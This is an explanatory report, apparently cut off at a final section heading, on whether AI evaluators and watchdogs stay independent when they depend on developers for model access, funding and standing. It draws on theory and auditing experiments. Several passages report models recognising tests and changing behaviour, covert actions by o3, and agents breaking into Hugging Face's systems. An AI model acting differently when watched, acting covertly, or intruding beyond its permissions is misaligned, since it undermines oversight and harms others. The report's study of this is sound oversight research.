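# The independence of AI auditors and watchdogs that rely on companies or governments for access

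## Who watches AI developers, and what they depend on

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and much of what the public knows about the dangers of those models comes from the companies. Outside people and organizations try to check what the companies say. They test models, review safety practices, investigate accidents, publish leaks and campaign for rules. This report calls all of them watchdogs. An external evaluator is a watchdog that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety practices, and an auditor is an external evaluator that checks those models or practices against a stated standard or claim.

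A watchdog can warn only about what it has seen, and the developer usually decides what that is, though sometimes a government does. Access dependence is the watchdog's reliance on permission that the developer or a government can refuse or withdraw. People disagree about whether this reliance changes what watchdogs say in public, and the question has become pressing now that AI companies present outside evaluators as a main safeguard on their own work.

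### The kinds of watchdog

Specialist research organisations, most of them nonprofits, do the best-known outside testing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), in Berkeley, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Apollo Research looks for deception by models, Redwood Research works on the risk of losing control of AI systems, and SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for evaluators.

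Commercial firms have begun to join them, including Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Governments run their own bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Academics audit models and study how to audit them. Campaigners and journalists mostly work without special access to models, relying on public documents and what people tell them. Some of those people are insiders, and an insider who reports suspected danger to someone able to act on it is a whistleblower. Insiders see more than any evaluator, but they depend on the developer for their salary.

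### What each level of access adds

Access comes in levels, and each one opens a question that the level below it leaves closed.

| Level | What the evaluator can use | Question it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | The released system, with its safeguards and usage limits | How does it treat an ordinary user? |
| Programming interface (API) before release | Automated queries in bulk to an unreleased model | What can the model do, measured often enough to trust the figure, before the public has it? |
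| Version with reduced safeguards | The model without its filters or trained refusals | What could someone do who got past the safeguards? |
| Model internals | The numbers inside the model as it computes, and the means to retrain it | Does it behave well only because it recognises a test? |
| Documents and staff | Training details, internal test results, interviews | Are the developer's claims about its own practices true? |
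| Embedded work | A desk, company hardware, internal systems | What is happening that nobody thought, or wished, to hand over? |

Researchers usually describe three levels of access to the model itself. Black-box access means sending queries and reading outputs, grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and white-box access opens the whole system. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) takes this scheme from a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, which argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. The 2026 paper adds two things the scheme leaves out: time and information about the model.

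Evaluators who have access only to the public product are limited for reasons that have little to do with skill. They start work after release, too late to affect the decision to release the model. The product's guardrails hide what the model could do without them, and Charnock and colleagues note that limits on use may prevent evaluators from running enough tests for a statistically meaningful result.

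The case for deeper access rests largely on evaluation awareness, a model's capacity to tell a test from real use and behave differently in each. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI on its o3 model, in which the researchers edited the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. Nobody can run this experiment through an ordinary API, because it does not let users edit the model's reasoning.

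Even a model's written reasoning misses some of its evaluation awareness, meaning its recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic examined the internals of its own model, Mythos Preview, and found unspoken signs of evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% in the model's written reasoning. An outsider with black-box access could not have checked that gap. Apollo Research concludes that outsiders should get the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers. Apollo is an evaluator and has a stake in getting more access, but the gap between the two figures is hard to dismiss.

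The benefit of deeper access still depends on the task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied three resources. Access *ℓ* ranged from the model's output alone, through its raw scores, to its hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its computation). Data *n* was the number of queries, and compute *p* was the size of the probe. For each combination, they recorded *P*(*ℓ*, *n*, *p*), the best score across their probe designs. An auditor can make up for missing access with more queries where a combination with low *ℓ* and high *n* gives the same *P* as one with high *ℓ* and low *n*.

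Data and compute mattered more than access for estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently. For spotting lies in the output of four language models, the first hidden layer opened to the auditor mattered most, and more access did not always help with kinds of lie absent from the probe's training data. Access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. That result matters most for watchdogs because it covers cheating by the developer. The first and last tasks used small classifiers that the researchers had trained, so the trade-offs between access, data and compute may differ for a frontier model.

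Access to documents and staff lets auditors investigate the company as well as the model. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an assessment in which METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with nonpublic information about how the companies used them. METR could then judge whether AI agents inside those companies might start running without permission, and whether the companies would notice. It could not have settled the second question by querying a public model, however many times it tried.

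Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with some of the access its employees have, are new. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (15 October 2026) reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

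Time matters at all of these levels. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, an independent evaluator often needs at least 20 business days. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five days for assessing OpenAI's model Astra, but SecureBio received four and reduced the scope of its assessment.

Developers provide most access beyond the public product voluntarily, and they choose their evaluators and set the terms. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary pledge at the White House to work with outside auditors. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have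 all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this.

### Six things a watchdog can depend on

Watchdogs need a developer's permission to investigate, but a developer can grant it and still withhold information. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026, outside investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues point out that the investigators could not query the main model involved.

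An evaluator has editorial independence when it decides its conclusions and publishes them without the developer's approval. Some evaluators lack this independence. Reuters reported that Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. Access also brings more routine secrecy. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, and covers METR's funding and relationships with AI companies as well as the models it sees. Some of what an outsider would want to know to judge METR's independence may therefore fall under the same rules as trade secrets.

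Watchdogs also depend on others for money, or for computing credits in its place. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) propose a useful criterion: whether the provider can take the resource back. They count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it runs, but a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. Across twelve African evaluation projects, they found that evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding and model access behind them never had more than partial independence. The sample is small and comes from places where computing power is scarce, but the distinction applies just as well in California.

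Protection from legal action matters most to watchdogs that have no contract with the developer. Researchers who test a model uninvited risk account bans and legal threats, so some have called for a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects good-faith research. Campaigners can also face subpoenas. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed more nonprofits than previously known.

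The last dependency, on future jobs and standing, is the hardest to document. The field is small, and people move between organisations. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. She told TIME, for *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and expected to press for safety more effectively from outside. Her case shows that someone can leave a developer in order to criticise it, but also how closely connected the people who test models are to those who build them.

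Watchdogs differ in how many of these dependencies they have. A campaigner needs no model access but may have to pay for a lawyer. A journalist needs sources and a funder. Transformer, a publication about AI, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Transformer says in its *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) that funders have no part in choosing or reviewing its stories. An external evaluator who tests unreleased models can have all six dependencies at once.

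### Why refusing payment is not enough: METR

METR has gone further than most organisations could to avoid taking developers' money. It takes no payment for its assessments, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It lists foundations, individual donors and the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies.

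METR is not short of funds either. In October 2024, its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* announced about $17 million for its work. By August 2026 it had raised roughly $71 million in commitments over six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. The news site Protos extrapolated this to $142 million a year in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, but pledges may not continue at that rate.

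METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, but does not regard them as compensation. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* says that the companies provide computing credits "in exchange for helping to test their models", which sounds much more like a trade. With $71 million in pledges, METR could presumably buy some of those tokens at the public price, but it cannot buy access to models that developers have not released.

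Of the 22 assessments in METR's *Featured Research*, the latest from September 2026, 19 are labeled "Partnership" and three "No company involvement". The three concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Every assessment of a closed model on the list involved the company that made it. METR could have tested some of those models through the public API after release, so the pattern partly reflects a choice to see more, but METR would lose a lot by reversing that choice. METR has disclosed, NPR reported, that its work with nonpublic models and its free use of computing power encourage a "cordial" relationship with AI companies.

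### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants distinguish two kinds of independence. An auditor is independent in fact if nothing improper sways its judgement, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew all its ties would have no reason to doubt its impartiality. An auditor can have either kind without the other.

Most public criticism of METR concerns whether it appears independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to recuse itself from auditing Anthropic. That seems a fair reading of how far the field is from accountancy, but it does not show that METR has softened a finding.

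A weaker charge concerns METR's donors. In September 2026, the Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic indirectly helps to pay for METR. Protos repeated the claim without checking it, but included Moskovitz's reply that his foundation holds all the shares and that he gets no personal benefit from them. Whether or not the claim is true, METR's donation rule, as METR summarises it, is limited because it covers the companies' employees but does not mention their shareholders. Accenture has a more direct problem because it also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the AI company's products. NPR found that the two firms' press releases about the evaluation work did not address this relationship.

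Disclosure rules deal better with financial ties and marriages than with friendships. Transformer bars reporters from directly covering a company that employs their spouse, but says it will not disclose friendships. Whether an evaluator is actually independent is even harder to judge from outside, because outsiders can't inspect a criticism it decided not to write. METR has partly described how it makes such decisions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it says that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, but that it stands by its conclusions.

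## Theories of how dependence keeps a watchdog quiet

An evaluator that hopes to work with a developer again has a reason to hold back criticism, even if nobody asks it to. Some theories explain this by what the evaluator stands to lose, and others by the influence of the people around it. The theories also differ on what would lead a silent watchdog to speak up.

### The price of publishing

The model below is an illustration, and its numbers don't describe any real evaluator. Suppose an evaluator gets access to a developer's models round after round, and each round is worth *V* to it. *V* can include money, research results, standing and the chance to make a model safer. The evaluator values the next round at a fraction *d* of the present one, the round after that at *d*², and so on. All its future access is then worth *dV* + *d*²*V* + *d*³*V* + …, which adds up to *dV*/(1 − *d*).

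Now the evaluator finds something bad. Publishing brings it a benefit *B*, which covers both the public good it does and any credit it earns, but raises the chance of losing all future access by *p*. It publishes only if

*B* > *p* · *dV*/(1 − *d*).

With *V* = 1 and *d* = 0.8, future access is worth 4. If publishing adds 30 percentage points to the chance of losing it (*p* = 0.3), the benefit of publishing has to exceed 1.2, which is more than the value of one round of access. At *p* = 0.05, the benefit only has to exceed 0.2. An evaluator would publish a finding worth 0.5 at the lower risk and withhold it at the higher one.

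This can happen without any threat, because *p* is the evaluator's own estimate. It might rest on a rumour about another evaluator, or just on knowing that the developer can refuse access. Even a developer that sincerely means to tolerate criticism could hear less of it than it would from an evaluator with guaranteed access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, similarly points out that even when an auditor's fee doesn't depend on the result, the auditor may believe that future work or continued access does.

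Refusing payment, as METR does, removes only the money from *V*. An evaluator that cares only about safety might value access more than a commercial firm would, because access is how it hopes to do good. Patience also makes the problem worse. At *d* = 0.9, future access is worth 9, and the threshold at *p* = 0.3 rises to 2.7.

The evaluator's incentives can also affect how the developer behaves. In an inspection game, an inspector decides whether to check while the other party decides whether to break the rules. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) draws on the well-known result that, in such games, how often the other party complies depends only on the inspector's payoffs. The other party cheats just often enough that the inspector does equally well by checking or not checking. If a check lowers the inspector's payoff by 0.2 and catching a violation raises it by 2, the other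 party cheats 10% of the time. If the inspector also expects to lose 1.2 in future access by reporting a violation, catching one is worth only 0.8, and the rate rises to 25%. Larger fines for the developer would not reduce it, because the inspector would respond by checking less. Real developers can't calibrate their conduct this finely, but the direction of the effect seems plausible.

The size of these effects in a real market is much less clear. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is hard to study when evaluators' independence affects the market, because formal models become intractable as the actors grow more varied and the feedback between them multiplies, and experimental data are not always available. The access model stays simple by including only one evaluator and one developer, so its thresholds are not forecasts.

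### What readers can infer from silence

In another invented example, one model in five has a serious problem, and an evaluator detects 80% of those problems and never raises a false alarm. In 1,000 evaluations, 200 models have a problem, and the evaluator finds 160 of them and misses 40.

In a simple example, an evaluator tests 1,000 models, 200 of which have a problem, and detects the problem in 160 of them. If it publishes every finding, 840 evaluations end without a critical report, and 40 of those models have a problem, so a reader who sees no criticism should put the chance of a problem at 4.8%. If the evaluator publishes only half of its findings, 920 evaluations end without a critical report and 120 of those models have a problem, which makes the chance 13%. For any share *s* of findings published, the chance is 0.2(1 − 0.8*s*)/(1 − 0.16*s*). If the evaluator publishes no findings,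 the chance is 20%, the same as before the evaluation.

A reader who wrongly assumes full candour therefore underestimates the risk by a factor of almost three. Reading the published reports more carefully wouldn't help, because every criticism in them is true. The reader needs to know *s*, which depends on reports that do not exist. Evaluators can also soften a finding instead of dropping it. A warning so mild that readers take it for a clean result counts as silence here.

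### Choosing a lenient evaluator

A developer doesn't need to influence anyone if it can choose who evaluates it. Suppose half of all evaluators publish everything they find and the other half publish only half of what they find. If chance decides who evaluates which model, a reader who sees no criticism should put the risk at about 9%. If developers always pick the lenient evaluators, the figure is 13% again, even though no evaluator has changed its behaviour. The lenient evaluators may sincerely have a higher bar for what counts as serious.

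*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) warns that companies often prefer auditors who give favourable evaluations and may "opinion-shop" for lax ones. Companies can also decide which auditors get privileged access. This selection then affects auditors' incentives. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that evaluators dependent on continuing demand from AI companies have a reason to produce favourable assessments.

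Adding more evaluators would not necessarily help, because the number of evaluators matters less than who chooses them. *The Credit Ratings Game*, by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, uses a model of credit rating agencies to show that competition can make a market less efficient by helping issuers shop for favorable ratings. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a large pool of auditors, and gives good reasons for it, but also recommends standard contract terms to discourage this kind of shopping.

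*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The scale runs from self-review to auditors who are appointed and paid by someone other than the audited party and have enforceable rights of access. Only that top grade deals with both selection and the fear of losing access. Most third-party algorithmic audits fall short of it because the audited party pays for them. Randomly assigning auditors would also stop developers from shopping for auditors, but AI policy researcher Keller Scholl notes in the opinion piece *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that it would remove the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve their methods.

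### How other people keep a watchdog quiet

Four further theories explain silence through the influence of other people. The main difference between them is whether the watchdog still privately disagrees.

Capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve those it oversees or share their outlook. The usual explanation is self-interest, such as the hope of a job in the industry. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak described another route, which he called cultural capture. He argued that regulators are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from people they see as part of their own group, as higher in status, or as members of their social circle. He recounts a 2010 visit to a large financial company by staff setting up the new US consumer finance bureau. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person,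 who worked for a bank regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most where overseers resemble the industry's people and know them socially, where the industry has prestige and a social purpose, and where the issues are highly technical. AI evaluation fits this description well, given the shared offices and friendships that METR discloses. But applying the theory to AI is an inference from finance, where Kwak claims only that cultural capture probably lent "a helping hand" to deregulation.

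A culturally captured watchdog has changed its mind, so guaranteeing its access would not bring the criticism back. Kwak similarly argues that a regulator who sides with an industry out of self-interest would accept a better offer from somebody else, but one who holds a belief partly for its prestige has trouble seeing where the belief came from.

People who falsify their preferences keep their private view but choose to convey a different one. The economist Timur Kuran, whose definitions appear in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, calls what a person would express without social pressure a private preference, and what the person actually conveys a public one. Falsification can go further than self-censorship, which is withholding a criticism because of expected consequences, without anyone demanding it. An evaluator censors itself when it leaves a worry out of a report,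 and falsifies when it tells a journalist that it has no worries. Kuran doesn't think everyone gives in. In a passage reproduced in the Substack post *Quick Take*, he writes that people also get satisfaction from showing integrity, even when they know it harms their reputation with powerful groups. That satisfaction is part of *B* in the access model.

In *The Spiral of Silence*, the pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann (1974) argued that silence can spread through a group because people fear isolation and watch which opinions are gaining ground. People who think their view is losing ground speak up less, which makes the view look rarer than it is and silences others who share it. This can happen without a powerful body, because the pressure comes from what people believe the majority thinks.

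In August 1972 Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann asked West Germans who expected their country to become socialist whether they would like to discuss the prospect with strangers on a train. Of those who welcomed it, 53% said yes, against 28% of those who saw it as a danger, although the worried group was much larger. The gap appeared whether or not people were interested in politics. But the train journey was imaginary, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. She also found minorities who were at least as willing to speak as the majority, and suggested that a long struggle can leave a "hard core" who no longer care about isolation. Some AI campaigners may belong to such a core. If so, their outspokenness is poor evidence that others feel free to speak.

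Information cascades involve no fear. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people deciding one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has a private clue that is right more often than not, and can see what earlier people decided but not their clues. If the first two adopt, the third does best to adopt even if her own clue points the other way. Others then can't infer her clue from her choice, so the fourth person faces the same situation, as does everyone after that. When each clue is right 75% of the time, about one group in five settles on the wrong answer, however many people join.

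The order in which people decide matters a great deal, because if the best-informed person decides first, everyone else follows, even if that person is only slightly better informed. A developer usually knows more than anyone else about its own model, and often publishes its assessment first. An outside evaluator with a weak contrary result from black-box tests could reasonably conclude that it had made a mistake and leave the result out.

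Deference means giving the judgement of someone with higher status more weight than the evidence warrants, or declining to contradict it. Following a better-informed judge is sensible, but it can turn into deference when people use prestige to guess who is well informed. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite psychological work suggesting that uncertain people rely on signs such as age and worldly success.

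Cascades are also easy to break, because one piece of public evidence can be enough, even if it is weaker than a single person's private clue. Conformity that rests on punishment, by contrast, gets firmer as more people conform. In a numerical example with clues that are right 75% of the time, the chance of reaching the right answer rose from 81% to 98% when public evidence arrived about ten times per thousand people. Evaluators would therefore do some good by publishing even ambiguous results.

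Sincere agreement can look the same as any of these from outside. The table lists observations that would help to separate them.

| Explanation | The watchdog's private view | What would tell it apart from sincere agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing access | Critical | The same evaluator publishes more of its findings once its access is secure |
| Selection | Sincerely lenient, or critical | Evaluators assigned at random criticise more than those the developer picks |
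| Cultural capture | Has moved towards the developer's | Evaluators judge the same evidence more harshly when they don't know whose it is, or when chance has given them fewer ties to the developer |
| Preference falsification | Critical | Anonymous answers are harsher than signed ones |
| Spiral of silence | Critical | Critics speak up after learning that many others agree with them |
| Information cascade | Follows earlier judgements | People disagree more when they judge before seeing others' conclusions, and a little new evidence shifts the consensus |

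Anonymous surveys can reveal preference falsification but will miss cultural capture, since a captured evaluator would give the same answer in private. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak (2013) recalled that the hard part of his work was telling cultural capture from ordinary ideology. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) conceded that regulatory decisions are "always overdetermined", meaning that they have more causes than would be needed to produce them. An evaluator may share a developer's outlook because the two have the same friends, because the evaluator has studied the evidence, or both.

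### Why dependence might do less harm

Evaluators need good reputations, which gives them a reason to be candid. *Frontier AI Auditing* holds that auditors' reputations depend almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their work. An evaluator that hid a danger could lose its reputation if the danger came to light. To add this to the access model, let *R* be the reputation at stake and *q* the chance of exposure. The evaluator now publishes if *B* + *qR* exceeds the threshold, so a large enough *qR* would overcome even a strong fear of losing access.

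But exposure may be unlikely or far off. Bolton and colleagues found that rating agencies are more prone to inflate ratings when investors are trusting and when failures that could hurt the agencies' reputation are less likely. Scholl argues that the penalties for the agencies' bad ratings before the 2008 crash took about a decade to arrive and never threatened the firms' survival. At *d* = 0.8 per year, a loss ten years away counts for only 11% of its full size today. Losing its reputation can destroy an auditor, as happened to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen when its clients abandoned it after Enron collapsed. But Enron's failure was impossible to miss, whereas if a dangerous AI model never causes an accident, nobody may ever learn that an evaluator kept quiet about it. Concern for reputation can also encourage silence, because developers may value an evaluator known for discretion.

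Developers also benefit from credible critics. In the example above, the estimated risk falls to 4.8% when a fully candid evaluator voices no criticism, but only to 13% when a half-candid one voices none. A developer that believes its model is safe should therefore want the stricter evaluator and be reluctant to punish it, which suggests that *p* may be lower than evaluators fear. But this argument works only if readers can tell strict evaluators from lenient ones. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers and evaluators generally negotiate individual contracts under strict confidentiality, and sometimes the public doesn't even learn who the evaluator was. The argument is also weakest in the most important case, when a developer suspects a serious problem and so has little to gain from a strict evaluator. Such a developer could tolerate frequent minor criticism, and benefit from looking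 tolerant, while an evaluator still feared its response to major criticism.

Private criticism may achieve more than public criticism, and this argument for staying quiet is the hardest to dismiss. An evaluator that raises a problem privately may get it fixed before release and may hear about the next one. Kwak accepts that the close relationships behind cultural capture can also help people share information and cooperate. The CFA Institute's *Corrupt or Collaborative* notes that financial regulators depend on firms for information and that it is difficult to say objectively whether such relationships are essential or corrupting.

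Whether private criticism makes up for public silence depends on how often it works. The evaluator in the earlier example, which publishes half of its 160 findings, could raise the other 80 privately. If the developer fixes all of them, only the 40 undetected problems remain among the 920 models without a critical report, or 4.3%. That is slightly better than under full publication, which led to no fixes in the example. If the developer fixes half, the figure is 8.7%, and if it fixes none, 13%. An evaluator that relies on private influence is in effect claiming a high rate of fixes, but only the evaluator and the developer can know the actual rate. The evaluator could support its claim by later publishing what it raised and what the developer did about it. The developer would probably also take private complaints more seriously if it believed the evaluator was willing to publish them.

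## Experiments on paid auditors, obedience and reporting wrongdoing

If fear of losing access keeps evaluators quiet, the same evaluator should say more when it has less to lose. Experiments can test this kind of prediction because researchers can randomly assign who depends on whom. The experiments in this section involved pollution auditors, accountants, students and members of the public, so applying their results to AI evaluators requires an inference, which some of the experiments support much better than others.

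### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested a different arrangement.

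Under the old system's rules, an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate, and the regulator could close a factory that filed no report. But the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Most of the factories were textile plants, where a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but factories paid only about 24,000 on average. At that price, some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

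The experiment covered 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers used chance to put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
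- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Toward the end of the second year, engineers also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old rules and found that auditors had often underreported it. For suspended particulate matter, a common air pollutant, auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59% over the limit and only 19% in that band. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

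The new rules cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not end them. Auditors still put 39% of the particulate readings in the band just below the limit, while the engineers put 14% there.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. Six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator mainly punished large violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was slightly over a limit, but in more than 70% when a plant exceeded the limit tenfold. The size of the average fall is less certain than its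 direction, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules contributed to it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14.

The most useful result on independence comes from audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new rules than under the old, so the reform did more than replace lenient auditors with strict ones. Cultural capture is also an unlikely explanation, because a firm that sincerely held a favorable view of the industry would presumably have held it at both kinds of plant.

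The experiment can't show which of the changes produced the results, because every plant under the new rules got random auditor assignment, central payment and re-checks together. Separating the effects of payment and assignment would have required one group of plants that paid auditors someone else had picked, and another that picked auditors someone else paid. Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small to divide further. They also expected some of the changes to achieve little alone. A plant that picks its own auditor can shop for a lenient one even if a central fund pays, and an assigned auditor can't do much measuring for a fee that doesn't cover the cost.

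In the access model, random assignment lowers the chance that an honest report will lose the auditor future work, while re-checks raise the chance that someone will expose a dishonest one. The Gujarat experiment changed both chances, but there are some signs that checking mattered in its own right. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just when the accuracy bonus began. At plants under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately after engineers had recently re-checked their work, perhaps because they realised that re-checks could happen at any plant. But the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonus, and they call the evidence on re-checks tentative.

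This is the strongest evidence in the section that an auditor's dependence on its client distorts what the auditor reports, and several of its features carry over to AI. A developer, like a factory under the old rules, chooses its evaluator and can choose a different one next time. The auditors were also professionals doing their normal jobs, with their income at stake.

The 80% figure does not apply to leading AI evaluators. It comes from a market in which many auditors seem to have made up their numbers for a low fee, and nothing suggests that these evaluators do anything similar. An evaluator that softens its wording has less to correct, so a similar reform would probably have a smaller effect.

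Re-checking an AI evaluator's work would also be harder than re-checking a pollution audit, where there is a legal limit and a second team can measure the same chimney a week or two later. A second team could re-run the evaluator's tests and compare the scores if the developer gave it the same access, but much of an evaluator's work is deciding how worrying a result is, which no instrument measures. A reform could easily copy Gujarat's central fund and leave out the re-checks, but the experiment gives no reason to expect the fund without them to work as well as the whole package.

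The law required the audits in Gujarat, an advantage that AI evaluators mostly lack. About 30% of the plants still filed no report in a typical year, under both sets of rules, but they risked a penalty. An AI developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could currently decline to be evaluated. Random assignment would also be harder in AI, which has only a few leading developers and a few evaluators able to test their models, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, though they add that recent American history shows concern for reputation is not enough without oversight.

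### Bias that auditors don't notice

An auditor may report a reading they know is false. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) looked at whether working for a client also changes what an auditor honestly believes.

Researchers gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms five invented cases with no clear answer under the accounting rules. One case concerned when a company should record its revenue. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor considering investing in the company. Everything else was the same.

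Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The gap is a little over a third of a standard deviation, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 4% of the time. When asked what the correct accounting would be, those who imagined working for the company also gave answers somewhat more favourable to it, but the published test statistic and probability for this difference don't match, so it is safer not to rely on this result.

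The eight-point gap is modest, but the manipulation was also mild. Participants had no real client, stood to earn nothing and didn't have to defend their answers to anyone. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", which revealed what was being tested. All the participants had recently left Arthur Andersen, and several were worried about how its collapse reflected on them. If anything, these auditors had reasons to try to appear impartial. But people sometimes answer hypothetical questions by playing the role they have been given, and this experiment can't rule that out.

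Two further experiments dealt with this by paying people to be accurate. In each, 112 members of the public took part in groups of four: a buyer, a seller, and an agent advising each of them. They all read the same information about a company, and the agents advised their clients on its value. Each agent then gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the $14 million valuation given by eight accounting and finance professors.

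In one of these experiments, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had affected them but not how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

Moore and colleagues also varied how the agents earned their money. Some received a flat fee, some a share of the client's gains, and some a small fee plus whatever future business the client chose to give them. The payment method did not significantly affect private valuations, and agents on a flat fee were biased too. But the experiment had only 56 agents across the three payment schemes, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

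Payment did affect what agents told their clients. Agents hoping for future business endorsed the client's own figure outright only 17% of the time, compared with about half the time for other agents. But two-thirds of the changes suggested by the agents hoping for business moved the figure further in the client's favour, so their disagreement was not a sign of independence. Similarly, an evaluator that often disagrees with a developer over details may be helping the developer make its case.

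The last experiment varied how well agents knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them without talking, and some chatted with them for a few minutes about their home towns and hobbies. Private valuations again leaned toward the client's interest, by $1.4 million among agents who never met their clients and $3.5 million among the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. A few minutes of small talk is also very different from the years of friendship between some AI evaluators and developers' staff.

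These results suggest that an evaluator could favor the developer it works with even if it refuses all payment, and that it would correct too little for any bias it suspected in itself. An anonymous survey would miss this bias, as it would miss cultural capture.

But the agents in the second and third experiments had an explicitly partisan job. They had read their client's valuation and advised the client before giving their own private view, so the client's number may simply have anchored that view. An AI evaluator's job is to be neutral, so the experiment with professional auditors is the better comparison, but it didn't measure private beliefs. AI evaluators do face the same kind of ambiguity as the auditors did in its five cases. Where no rule sets how much deception by a model is too much, an honest evaluator's judgement has plenty of room to drift.

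### Obeying an authority

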